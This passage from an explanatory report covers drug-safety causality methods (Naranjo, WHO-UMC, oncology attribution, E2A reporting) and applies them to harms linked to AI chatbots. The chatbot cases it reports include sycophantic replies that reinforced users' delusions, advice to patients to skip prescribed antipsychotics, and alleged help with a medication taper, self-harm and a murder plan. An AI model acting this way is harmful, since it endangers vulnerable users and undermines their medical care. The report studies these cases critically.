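| 5. Could something else have caused it on its own? | −1 | +2 | Yes, the antibiotic: −1 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Not tried: 0 |
| 7. Did the blood or another fluid contain the drug at a toxic level? | +1 | 0 | Not measured: 0 |
| 8. Did it get worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
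| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this drug or a similar one before? | +1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Yes, blood tests: +1 |
| Total | | | 5, "probable" |

### Six categories without points

The second method comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, and assessors call it WHO-UMC. The assessor considers the case as a whole and picks the category that fits best:

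| Category | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; disease or other drugs cannot explain the event; plausible response to stopping the drug; a specific, recognised disorder or drug effect; satisfactory rechallenge, if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable timing; disease or other drugs are an unlikely explanation; reasonable response to stopping the drug |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event; information about stopping the drug may be missing |
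| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and disease or other drugs offer a plausible explanation |
| Conditional | The assessor is waiting for more information |
| Unassessable | The report does not allow a judgment, and better information is not available |

Under WHO-UMC, the man's liver damage is only "possible", because the antibiotic could also explain it. The questionnaire subtracts a point for the antibiotic, but the other answers add enough points to offset this.

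Now suppose the pharmacy's records show he never collected the antibiotic, and tests rule out every other cause. This matters a great deal to his doctor, but it doesn't change his Naranjo category. Question 5 is now worth +2 instead of −1, which raises his score from 5 to 8, and both scores count as "probable". His WHO-UMC category does move up, from "possible" to "probable".

The two methods also treat missing information differently. If a report gives only the names of a new drug and an event, every answer on the Naranjo scale is "do not know" and the score is 0. A score of 0 makes the drug a "doubtful" cause, which by definition means that something else was likely responsible, even though there is no evidence of that. An assessor using WHO-UMC would classify the same report as "conditional/unclassified" or "unassessable/unclassifiable".

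### Attribution in cancer trials

In US cancer trials, the clinical team judges whether the drug caused an event separately from assigning the CTCAE grade, and calls this judgment "attribution". Its five levels are unrelated (the event is clearly not related to the drug), unlikely (doubtfully related), possible (may be related), probable (likely related) and definite (clearly related).

NCI lists causes for the team to consider: the trial treatment, existing conditions such as diabetes, other medicines such as steroids, and other causes such as an accidental injury. But the definitions don't explain how to weigh them against each other. If the man with epilepsy were in a cancer trial, one clinician could call his liver damage "possible" and another "probable" without either breaking a rule.

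*Improving attribution of adverse events in oncology clinical trials* (2019) proposes cutting the five levels to two or three and recording patients' health more fully when they enter a trial. Fewer levels would remove some disagreements, such as whether a drug's role is "possible" or "probable". The better records seem more useful, because a clinician can't rule out an earlier illness as the cause if nobody recorded it.

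### Which clues carry the weight?

Questions 2, 4 and 5 of the questionnaire, on timing, rechallenge and alternative causes, can each change the total by three points, while no other question can change it by more than two. Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment Tool*, point out that nobody has justified the exact weights or the cut-offs. Giving the most weight to these three questions is easier to defend.

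*Timing* can rule a drug out, because a drug can't cause an illness that began before the first dose. It is much weaker evidence that the drug caused the event. Question 2 of the questionnaire covers only whether the event came after the drug, so a rash two years later gets the same two points as a rash two hours later. LiverTox criticises the questionnaire for ignoring the specific time to onset, which matters a lot in liver damage. Under WHO-UMC, assessors do consider whether the interval is plausible.

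*Dechallenge*, or stopping the drug, earns only one point. Many complaints go away by themselves, and patients often stop or start other treatments at the same time. Stopping the drug also can't help assessors when the harm is permanent or the patient dies. Mouton and colleagues' assessors were unsure how to apply one method to patients who had died.

*Rechallenge* means that the same patient takes the drug again, and it is the closest thing to an experiment on one patient. If the event returns (a positive rechallenge), coincidence is a less likely explanation. But doctors rarely want to repeat a dangerous reaction on purpose. Only 0.4% of the 1.48 million US reports from 2024 mentioned a positive rechallenge, according to Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*.

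The instructions in LiverTox allow a "yes" to question 4 without a rechallenge if the link is already well known and a rechallenge is impossible for clinical or ethical reasons. This seems hard to justify, because the patient's score gains two points for a rechallenge that nobody did, and the score already includes a point for the earlier reports under question 1.

*Alternative causes* are the hardest to judge. An assessor should answer "no" to question 5 only after systematically looking for other explanations and excluding them, and few reports allow this. This question also made the difference between "possible" and "probable" for the tuberculosis patient with psychosis.

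### One patient or two groups?

A trial can show that a drug causes headaches without showing whose headaches it caused. Suppose 1,000 people take a drug and 1,000 similar people take a placebo. In the drug group, 200 people get headaches, compared with 150 in the placebo group. If chance doesn't explain the gap, the drug caused about 50 extra headaches. But all 200 people took the drug before their headache, and most of their records probably look the same. An assessor could reasonably call every case "possible", even though about 150 of those people would have had a headache anyway.

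Comparing groups can also miss rare drug effects. If one person in 1,000 has a severe allergic reaction minutes after each of two doses, the difference between the groups is far too small to be statistically significant. That person's case is much better evidence that the drug caused the reactions than the group rates are.

*Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* advises researchers to try to identify what caused a harm where they can, but to record harms in both groups because single events are so hard to attribute.

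Placebo groups also test attribution, since an inactive pill can't cause a drug reaction. In two cancer trials, one in advanced lung cancer and one after surgery for a gastrointestinal tumour, 398 patients took a placebo and had 7,736 adverse events. Clinicians judged 47% of the events in the first trial and 50% in the second to be at least possibly related to the study drug.

In a blinded trial, the clinician doesn't know who is taking the drug, so "possible" is a reasonable answer for a nauseous patient who may be taking it. The mistake is to add up the "possible" events later and present them as the drug's side effects. But blinding doesn't explain why attributions in these trials changed between visits. When a patient had the same event at several visits, the attribution changed at least once in 36% of cases in the lung cancer trial and 31% in the other.

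In nine placebo-controlled trials of cancer treatment, prevention and symptom relief, with 2,155 patients in total, clinicians overestimated how often the treatment caused adverse events, including fatigue, nausea and constipation. For common symptoms like these, a blinded trial probably loses little by dropping attribution and comparing how often the events occur in each group.

The trial itself may cause some of the events in placebo groups. *Rapid overview of systematic reviews of nocebo effects reported by patients taking placebos in clinical trials* found that almost half of patients on placebo have adverse events attributed to the drug, and that one in 20 drops out because of them. It argues, from a comparison with untreated patients, that misattribution and the natural course of illness are unlikely to explain these events. Expecting side effects may bring them on. Taking the pill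 can then cause an event even though its ingredients don't. Neither WHO-UMC nor the five attribution levels make this distinction, but question 6 of the Naranjo questionnaire covers it.

### How far do assessors agree?

Naranjo and colleagues first had two physicians and four pharmacists classify 63 suspected reactions from medical journals as definite, probable, possible or doubtful, using only written definitions. Pairs of assessors chose the same category for 41% to 57% of the cases. Six weeks later, the assessors judged the same cases with the questionnaire, and agreement rose to between 83% and 92%. Agreement stayed high when they repeated the exercise four months later.

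Mouton and colleagues cite two later comparisons in which the questionnaire produced no better agreement than unstructured judgment. The first test, which was more favorable, was run by the people who wrote the questions and used published case reports, which tend to be fuller than hospital notes.

Gallagher and colleagues had trouble using the Naranjo scale in a study of children. Some of the children repeatedly developed a fever with a low neutrophil count after courses of chemotherapy. The researchers all considered these reactions definite, but the cases didn't reach the 9 points the scale requires for that category. They replaced the points with a flowchart, the Liverpool tool, which produces similar categories.

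| Source | Method | Cases and assessors | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues | Written definitions | 63 published reports, six assessors | 0.21 to 0.37 |
| Naranjo and colleagues | Naranjo | The same | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| Gallagher and colleagues | Naranjo | 40 hospital cases, seven assessors | 0.45 |
| Gallagher and colleagues | Liverpool | The same | 0.48 |
| Mouton and colleagues | WHO-UMC | 48 hospital cases, two of four assessors for each | 0.61 |
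| Mouton and colleagues | Liverpool | The same cases, the other two assessors | 0.27 |
| LiverTox | Naranjo | 225 suspected liver injuries, two reviewers | 0.17 |
| LiverTox | RUCAM, a scale for liver injury | The same | 0.71 |

In Gallagher and colleagues' test, the same seven people judged the same 40 cases with both methods. They reached "definite" in 8 of 280 judgments with the questionnaire and in 125 of 280 with the flowchart. Agreement between assessors was about equal for the two methods, so it doesn't show which was closer to the truth. Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017) also note in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* that verdicts vary with the method, even though most methods have features in common.

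Mouton and colleagues were the first outside group to test agreement on the Liverpool tool, and they found that assessors agreed more when using the less structured WHO-UMC method. The study had only 48 cases, and its assessors were used to judging cases as a whole and had practised with the Liverpool flowchart on just ten. Even so, the result counts against the assumption that more structure always brings more agreement.

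Most of the disagreement came from two questions that need clinical judgment. One asks how likely it is that an underlying disease caused the event, and the clinicians were much more willing than the pharmacists to answer "low". Naranjo and colleagues had found the same thing in 1981, when question 5 caused the most disagreement and pharmacists were more likely to answer "I do not know".

The liver injury results resemble those of the neonatal severity scale, where agreement was excellent only for events that had their own table. The general questionnaire includes questions about placebos and toxic drug levels, which rarely help with liver injury. RUCAM, which is specific to the liver, produced far better agreement on the same cases.

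### Language models as assessors

The US regulator received more than two million reports in 2025, far too many for experts to assess each one carefully. In 2026, several groups tested whether language models could help.

Ha and colleagues used WHO-UMC on 55 US reports, most of which named several drugs, making 337 judgments in all. The three experts who set the standard disagreed too much in a first pilot to continue, so they discussed how to read the criteria and tried again with new cases. On the final set, they agreed with a kappa of 0.76. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a kappa of 0.64 with the experts' majority verdict.

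With its best settings, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts on 80% of the judgments. A program that always answered "unlikely" would have matched them on 61%, because the experts gave that verdict to 61% of the pairs. The model did worst on "possible". Of the pairs the experts called "possible", it gave the same verdict for only 28% and called 41% "unlikely". These errors matter because "possible" is the threshold for an adverse reaction. The reports were also easier than most, since the researchers had chosen ones with exact dates for every drug. The model was last updated in June 2025, and newer models may well do better.

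In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) divided the Naranjo questionnaire among four AI agents. One searched the medical literature, one checked the drug's label, one decided whether the event was an objective sign, and one weighed the clinical evidence. Across 215 US reports with 1,562 drug-event pairs, the resulting categories matched those of human experts for 79.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.59.

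However, a junior assessor, rather than the agents, assigned the scores by reading the agents' reasoning and turning it into points. A junior assessor, apparently the same one, had also made the first round of expert judgments, so the two sets of scores were probably not independent. A single report supplied 371 of the pairs.

Assessors agreed perfectly on questions 4 and 6 to 9, but only because every answer was worth 0. The reports had nothing usable on rechallenge, placebos, toxic levels, dose changes or earlier reactions, so half of the questionnaire added nothing to the scores. On alternative causes, where the reports gave assessors something to judge, kappa was only 0.27.

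In Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues' *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 assigned the points itself. It chose the same category as the experts for only 45% of 723 reports, and the correlation between its total scores and theirs was 0.08.

Much of the gap came from question 2. Most reports had no treatment dates, so the experts nearly always answered "do not know". GPT-5.2 often gave two points, inferring from the context that the event had followed the drug. This inference is usually sensible, because people rarely blame a drug for something that happened before they took it. A clearer instruction on how to score missing dates could settle the difference.

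Agreement rose to 72% when Heckmann and colleagues adjusted the randomness of the model's answers separately for each report. But they found the best setting using the experts' answers, which wouldn't be available for a new report.

### The case for showing the reasoning

For most reactions, no test reveals the true cause, so these studies can't show whose verdicts are correct. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged this and used the consensus of three experts as one of their standards, but all three were among the questionnaire's authors.

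A better reason to use structured methods is that they make an assessor's reasoning visible. Critics have called unstructured judgment "neither reproducible, valid, nor accountable", and accountability is the easiest of the three to fix. If one doctor writes only "probable" and another only "possible", nobody can tell why they differ. If both fill in the questionnaire, a colleague may see that they disagree only about the antibiotic, and that a call to the pharmacy would settle it. Mouton and colleagues note that some researchers object to methods that aim for the highest agreement, because disagreement helps show how uncertain a case is.

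A structured method can also leave out evidence. In about half of the assessments with the Liverpool flowchart, the path ended before the questions about rechallenge and earlier reactions, so that information could not affect the verdict. A questionnaire that includes every question avoids this, as long as someone keeps the answers. An assessor who later sees the epilepsy patient's pharmacy records can change one answer and recalculate if the file contains all ten, but has to start again if it contains only the word "probable".

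## Can the same causal questions be answered for an AI system?

Most questions assessors ask about a drug also make sense for a chatbot, and for some the evidence is better. A patient may misremember when she took a pill, whereas a chat log has the time and wording of every message. But a chatbot's effect depends on how a person interprets its words, and a log shows that only indirectly.

| Question | AI equivalent | Evidence needed |
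|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did the harm begin after the person saw the system's output? | Dated logs; a dated account of the first symptoms |
| Mechanism | Could this output plausibly lead to this harm? | The exact output; studies of how people react to such outputs |
| Dose | Did the harm grow with more use? | Hours and messages per day; a count of the risky replies |
| Dechallenge | Did the person recover after they stopped using the system? | The date they stopped; all other treatment at the time |
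| Rechallenge | Did the harm return when they started again? | The same, plus the model version each time |
| Alternative causes | Could something else explain the harm? | Medical history, drug use, sleep, recent stress |

Psychiatric harm linked to chatbots is a demanding test of these questions, because psychosis has many causes and often starts gradually.

### Timing, mechanism and dose

Shah and Morrin describe a man in his 30s who gave his doctors a transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT. The conversation began after he had taken magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and it ended in the emergency department. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs a more likely cause of his mania than the chatbot. But the chatbot also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed, and he cited that advice when he refused the medication. The refusal is a separate event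 from the mania, and there is a much stronger case that the chatbot contributed to the refusal.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old patient for whom the same distinction matters. He already had psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot, so the chatbot can't explain how the illness started. But it encouraged him to skip doses, which probably helps explain why his tablets were not working.

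Chat logs show when someone used a chatbot, but not when their illness began. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep less, avoid friends and have strange new ideas, all of which could lead them to talk to a chatbot all night. The user's own messages can help, because they show when an idea first appeared and who raised it. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) read the logs of a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother. She had started by asking whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. The chatbot warned her that a full copy of his consciousness was impossible, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy.

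A log can also be incomplete. Shah and Morrin point out that their patient may have had other chats they never saw. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that some people disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they told it.

The usual explanation for how a chatbot could do this is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that sycophancy and false statements by the chatbot interact with the user's vulnerabilities and habits. There is good evidence for the chatbot's part in this. One team wrote 79 prompts with psychotic content, each with a matched ordinary prompt, and gave them all to three versions of ChatGPT, according to NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*. Blinded clinicians rated the replies. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT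 unwittingly reinforces users’ psychotic ideations* reports that every version gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable. In tests with simulated users, summarised in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, models reinforced delusions to varying degrees, especially when the user only hinted at them.

There is much less evidence that such replies make people ill. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review from June 2026, found that no reported case had established a causal link. It leaves open whether AI triggered the delusions, amplified them or merely became part of them. People with psychosis have long had delusions about television and radio, and nobody concludes that either caused the illness. Pierre and colleagues think their patient's logs show that the chatbot did more than feature in her delusion,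 because it answered her and encouraged the belief as it formed.

Hours of use are an easy measure of dose, but they are hard to interpret because risk also depends on what the chatbot says. Three hours of conversation about recipes is not the same exposure as 20 minutes about the user being a prophet, so an assessor would need to count the risky replies as well as the hours. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk builds up over a long dialogue, and cites surveys that link heavier use with worse mental health. Such surveys can't easily show which came first, since unhappy people may talk to chatbots more.

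Sleep loss also makes causation harder to judge. Pierre and colleagues' patient had missed 36 hours of sleep while on call before she first opened the chatbot, and then stayed up another night talking to it. The sleep she lost at work is an alternative cause, but the second sleepless night is arguably part of the chatbot's effect. An assessor who lists "sleep deprivation" as a competing explanation for the whole episode would therefore understate the chatbot's possible role.

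### Stopping, restarting and rerunning

Doctors treating psychosis almost never stop a patient's chatbot use without changing anything else. Shah and Morrin's patient had a care plan that included "no ChatGPT", but he also took an antipsychotic for a time, slept properly again and stayed off psychedelic drugs. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's patient cut down on his chatbot, Noah, during the same three months in which long-acting injections replaced his tablets. Both men improved, but either the treatment or the change in chatbot use could explain it, and no ethical doctor would withhold treatment to find out which.

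Pierre and colleagues' patient comes closest to a positive rechallenge. She recovered in hospital, went back to ChatGPT, and three months later again believed that she was in contact with her brother. But her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant medication, and she had slept little because of air travel. OpenAI had also moved her from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say that the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. The relapse may therefore be evidence against the chatbot's role, because she became ill again largely without the kind of replies suspected of causing the first episode. A drug rechallenge would be similarly hard to interpret if the manufacturer had changed the active ingredient between the two courses.

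Engineers can also repeat the same conversation a hundred times if the developer has saved the old model, a test with no close equivalent in a patient. They need the exact version, the hidden instructions, anything the chatbot had stored about the user, and the settings that control randomness. Suppose the reply that the woman isn't crazy appears in 70 of 100 reruns with the old version, but only five of 100 with a newer one. The reply was then not a rare result, and a different version would usually have avoided it. After he recovered, Shah and Morrin's patient tried an informal version of this test by putting the same prompt into a different language model, and received a suggestion to speak to a doctor or other health professional.

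A rerun repeats the exposure but not the person's reaction, just as testing another pill from the same batch can show that the batch was contaminated but not that it made this patient ill. Long conversations are also hard to rerun because each message depends on the reply before it. If the chatbot had told the woman to go to bed at her tenth message, she would not have written the same eleventh message, so a rerun that keeps her original messages would have her answering something the chatbot never said. Researchers can use a simulated user who responds to the new replies, but that user can't develop psychosis.

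Rerunning an AI system is far more informative when no human reaction comes between the output and the harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), which introduced CSET's harm framework, gives the example of the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's AI model struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians. Engineers could run a corrected model on the sensor recordings and calculate whether the car would have braked in time.

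### Other explanations

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. When her parents brought her to hospital, she had delusions of grandeur and was hearing voices. She probably also had a virus, had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, and had a family history of mood disorders. Doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder. The diagnosis makes it more likely that she would have become ill at some point without the chatbot, but it doesn't show that she would have become ill that week or with those beliefs.

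Danish psychiatrists have since described a case that supports a causal role better than the others do, because it has fewer competing explanations. A student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, became manic over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. He generally slept about eight hours a night, according to his smartwatch. He recovered without taking the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. Other explanations remain possible, since he was also finishing a thesis while several relatives were seriously ill, and a first manic episode can occur at his age without chatbot use.

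### What news reports and patient records can show

Few public accounts contain this much detail. Chung and colleagues reviewed 71 news articles covering 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with complete severity coding, 40 described a death, 14 moderate harm and five minor or unclear harm. Deaths featured in 19 of 21 articles about minors and 17 of 35 about adults. These figures count articles, so a death that six newspapers covered could count six times, and they reflect what editors choose to print at least as much as what chatbots do.

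The grades also don't match those in drug safety. Chung and colleagues coded ten of the 12 articles about psychiatric hospital stays as "moderate harm". Under the general wording of the CTCAE, an event that requires a hospital stay is grade 3, or severe.

The most common causal word was "alleged", in 33 of the 61 articles, followed by "contributed to" in 14 and "caused" in five. "Alleged" is probably weak evidence of how likely the link was, because nearly all the articles with coded information on legal action mentioned a lawsuit, and reporters use the word for any claim that a court hasn't decided.

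Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 articles, and police or medical documents were in only one. Only four of all 71 articles acknowledged another possible explanation, and 38 gave no information on the person's psychiatric history. Readers therefore often learn what the chatbot wrote but not whether the person was already ill. Under the WHO-UMC system, an assessor who had only such an article could rarely rate the causal link higher than "possible", and would often have to rate it "unassessable".

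Patient records fill some of these gaps. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, the Danish study behind news reports in February 2026, searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and agreed that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients, including 11 with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders. They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for company.

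The design can show that clinicians see such cases in ordinary care. It can't show what would have happened to the 38 patients without a chatbot, and the researchers state that the notes are not evidence of a causal effect. It also can't show how common the problem is, because nobody asked every patient about chatbots. The criteria were broad enough to include a patient whose delusion was about a chatbot, even if the chatbot had done nothing to encourage it.

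Some later descriptions made stronger causal claims than the study did. Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, as saying that chatbot use appears to "contribute significantly" to the consolidation of delusions. The AI-generated explanation in the OECD incident monitor's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* goes further, stating that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". A database that recorded the event separately from the causal judgment could have listed 38 suspected cases without claiming more than the study did.

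Bergson and colleagues found many cases in their US records dating from after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. The timing is consistent with a causal role, but the number of chatbot users and doctors' awareness of the problem were probably rising at the same time.

### Naming the event without naming a cause

Many of the names for these cases imply that the AI caused the harm. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) uses "iatrogenic", a medical word for harm caused by treatment, while acknowledging that its evidence is anecdotal. Pierre prefers "AI-associated psychosis" to the popular "AI psychosis", according to UCSF (2026).

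*Digital Adverse Events* proposes the term "digital adverse event" instead of "AI-induced psychosis", which it rejects as too narrow and as implying more about the cause than the evidence supports. A digital adverse event is an unintended negative outcome "temporally associated" with the use of a digital system. It may affect a person's thinking, emotions, behaviour, relationships or mental health. Emotional dependence and social withdrawal count as well as psychosis.

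This is the drug-safety idea of an adverse event, and it would let a clinic record the woman's psychosis on the day of her admission. But the abstract's definition sets no time limit, and so many people now use chatbots that a large share of all psychiatric crises will follow some chatbot use. Another weakness is that one of the five axes for classifying events is "presumed mechanism", which requires a guess about how the harm came about, yet none of them records how likely the system is to have contributed at all. A separate causality rating would fix this.

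### What plaintiffs and OpenAI argue

Plaintiffs in the current lawsuits mostly argue that the product's design caused the harm. A California man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT lacked safeguards, deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. A mother makes a similar claim about the chatbot's design and her daughter's death in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law filed three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence over a 15-year-old's death and other mental health harms.

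The man's bipolar disorder is an obvious alternative cause of his delusions, but it could also have made a chatbot that agreed with them especially dangerous for him. Someone reading the logs could tell whether the chatbot's replies encouraged him, but not how the episode would have gone without those replies.

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a more specific causal chain. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. An assessor could compare the schedule in the log with the pills she had left and the medical findings on her death. The hardest question would be whether she had already decided to stop taking the medication. If she had, a gradual schedule might have been safer than stopping all at once, although a reply directing her to her doctor would have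 been safer still.

In another case, a woman is suing OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI's main defence is that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and no obligation to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This is a serious argument about liability, since a chatbot sees only what a user types and the gunman chose to shoot. But whether OpenAI met its legal duties is a separate question from whether ChatGPT's replies influenced the gunman or he would have acted anyway.

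A court's verdict can't replace a causality assessment because the two use different standards of proof. US civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, whereas in drug safety a reasonable possibility that the drug caused an event is enough to call it an adverse reaction. An event can therefore belong in a safety database even if the plaintiff lost in court over it.

### Misuse, mistaken trust and chains of systems

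CSET's framework requires a direct link between the AI system and the harm. Hoffmann and Frase test for this link by asking whether the harm would have happened if the system had not been involved or had behaved differently. They use the test to exclude a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check.

They count deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography, as AI harm. This is sensible, because a pathologist can find that morphine killed a man without knowing whether he, his doctor or a murderer gave it to him. But the test becomes awkward when the user could have got the same help elsewhere. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. If she could have found similar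 advice in an online forum, the plan might not pass the test, even if she used every line of it. The delusions might still pass, because people on a forum might have challenged them.

The test can work unusually well when a clinician accepts a wrong recommendation, provided someone recorded what the clinician thought beforehand. Angioni and Di Bello suggest that the software sometimes ask for a brief diagnosis before showing its own. In their example, a doctor seeing a patient with chest pain considers reflux, anxiety and a heart problem. The AI's answer focuses on reflux and anxiety, and the doctor puts off the heart test. An assessor who has the doctor's first list can see what changed after the AI's answer. However, doctors who have just recorded an opinion may be less easily swayed, so cases sampled this way could make the AI look safer than it is in everyday use.

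Angioni and Di Bello attribute such events to the interaction between the clinician and the AI, including the interface, the training and the time pressure. This is fairer than blaming the prescriber, but an assessor still needs to record each factor separately so that people know whether to change the model or give the doctor more time.

With several AI systems in a chain, the test can give plainly wrong answers. Suppose two systems check welfare claims, and a flag from either one stops the payment. Both wrongly flag the same woman. In a hospital, meanwhile, one system mishears a dose of 15 mg as 50 mg, and a second system that should catch dangerous doses misses it. Engineers could rerun both cases with every combination of faulty and corrected systems:

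| First system | Second system | Does the woman lose her payment? | Does the patient get an overdose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Faulty | Yes | Yes |
| Corrected | Faulty | Yes | No |
| Faulty | Corrected | Yes | No |
| Corrected | Corrected | No | No |

The woman would still have lost her money if only one of the welfare systems had been corrected, so neither counts as a cause under the test, even though together they caused the loss. In the hospital, correcting either system would have prevented the overdose, so both count as causes. Engineers who change only one system at a time would therefore miss the welfare problem. To test all the combinations, they need saved versions of every system and the messages that passed between them, which are hard to get when different companies own the systems.

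### Should "contributed" be its own category?

The question "Would this have happened without the AI?" is also inadequate when the AI made an event worse or longer but didn't start it. Without ChatGPT, Shah and Morrin's patient would probably still have become manic, but he might have accepted treatment sooner. It is better to ask whether, without the AI, the event would have happened at the same time, with the same severity and for as long.

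The words "without the AI" are ambiguous too. They could mean no chatbot at all, or the same chatbot giving a better reply. If a man describes signs of a stroke and the chatbot fails to tell him to call an ambulance, he may be no worse off than if he had asked nobody, but he is much worse off than if the chatbot had given the right advice. Hoffmann and Frase's wording allows both comparisons, so the assessor should record which one they used.

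Existing causality scales don't handle partial causes well. *Remote Monitoring for Rheumatoid Arthritis Flare During Drug Tapering*, a study protocol, applies a drug-style scale to electronic questionnaires and activity monitoring. An event is "possibly" related if there is some evidence of a link but other factors "may have contributed", and "probably" related only if other factors are unlikely to have had an influence. On this scale, a chatbot that certainly made an existing psychosis worse could never be a "probable" cause, because the psychosis is another factor.

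"Contributed" should therefore be recorded separately from "possible" and "probable", because it describes the part the AI played rather than how sure the assessor is. A record could have one field for the role (main cause, contributor or no apparent role) and another for the likelihood that the AI played it. Without a further rule, "contributor" would become the easy answer for every case, so an assessor who chooses it should have to name what the AI changed, such as the onset, severity or length of the illness or the person's treatment, and cite the evidence. For Shah and Morrin's patient, the change would be his refusal of the antipsychotic, and the evidence would be the chatbot's advice against it in the transcript and his own explanation in the notes.

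## Which events must be reported, and how quickly?

The causality assessment and the event's seriousness and expectedness help determine whether the company running a drug trial has to alert regulators within days. The severity grade, which runs from 1 to 5, doesn't count directly.

### How a drug company decides

E2A, the FDA guideline that defines these terms, comes down to three questions:

1. Is the event serious, for example because it killed the patient or led to a hospital stay?
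2. Is it reasonably possible that the drug caused the event?
3. Is the event unexpected? For a drug that isn't yet on the market, the company checks its Investigator's Brochure, which tells the trial's doctors what it knows about the drug's effects.

If the answer to all three is yes, the company has 15 calendar days to send regulators a report. If the reaction killed the patient or threatened her life, the company has seven calendar days to report and eight more to send a fuller account. The count starts when the company first knows that the case qualifies.

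Five invented events show how little the grade settles:

| Event in a trial | CTCAE grade | Serious? | Possibly caused by the drug? | Unexpected? | Urgent report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A severe headache keeps a patient in bed for a day | 3 | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| A patient feels faint after her first dose, and the hospital keeps her in overnight | 1, going by her symptoms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within 15 days |
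| A patient goes into hospital with a platelet count of 8,000, a reaction the brochure describes | 4 | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| A patient dies as a passenger in a car crash | 5 | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| A patient dies of liver failure, and the brochure lists only mild hepatitis | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within 7 days |

The company must report the fainting patient's case even though it has the lowest grade in the table, but it does not have to report one of the two deaths urgently.

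A case meets the causality requirement if either the doctor who reported it or the company suspects a link to the drug. The company therefore can't keep a case from regulators by disagreeing with the doctor.

Companies have to consider whether an event was expected because urgent reports are meant to give regulators new information. Under E2A, an event that is more specific than the brochure describes still counts as unexpected, which makes it harder for a company to avoid reports by describing side effects very broadly. If the brochure lists acute kidney failure and a patient develops interstitial nephritis, a particular kind of kidney inflammation, the company has to report it. A reaction more severe than the brochure describes, like the liver failure in the table, is also unexpected. The company has to keep reporting new cases of an unexpected reaction until it has amended the brochure.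 If an expected reaction becomes clearly more frequent, the increase may also need a rapid report.

Nobody knows everything about a case within seven days, so E2A sets a minimum of four elements for a valid report:

- an identifiable patient
- a suspect drug
- an identifiable person or other source who reported the case
- an event that is serious and unexpected and, in a trial, has a reasonably suspected link to the drug

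The company sends what it has and looks for the rest afterwards. A full case report adds the patient's age, sex and medical history, the drug's batch number and dose, and the dates when the patient started and stopped taking it. It gives the same details for the patient's other medicines. For the reaction itself, it records the onset, the severity, the reason it counts as serious, the results of any dechallenge (stopping the drug) or rechallenge (restarting it), and the outcome. The electronic format that regulators now use, E2B(R3), has coded fields for this information. For each pair of drug and event, several assessors can also record their own judgments of whether the drug caused the event, along with the method they used.

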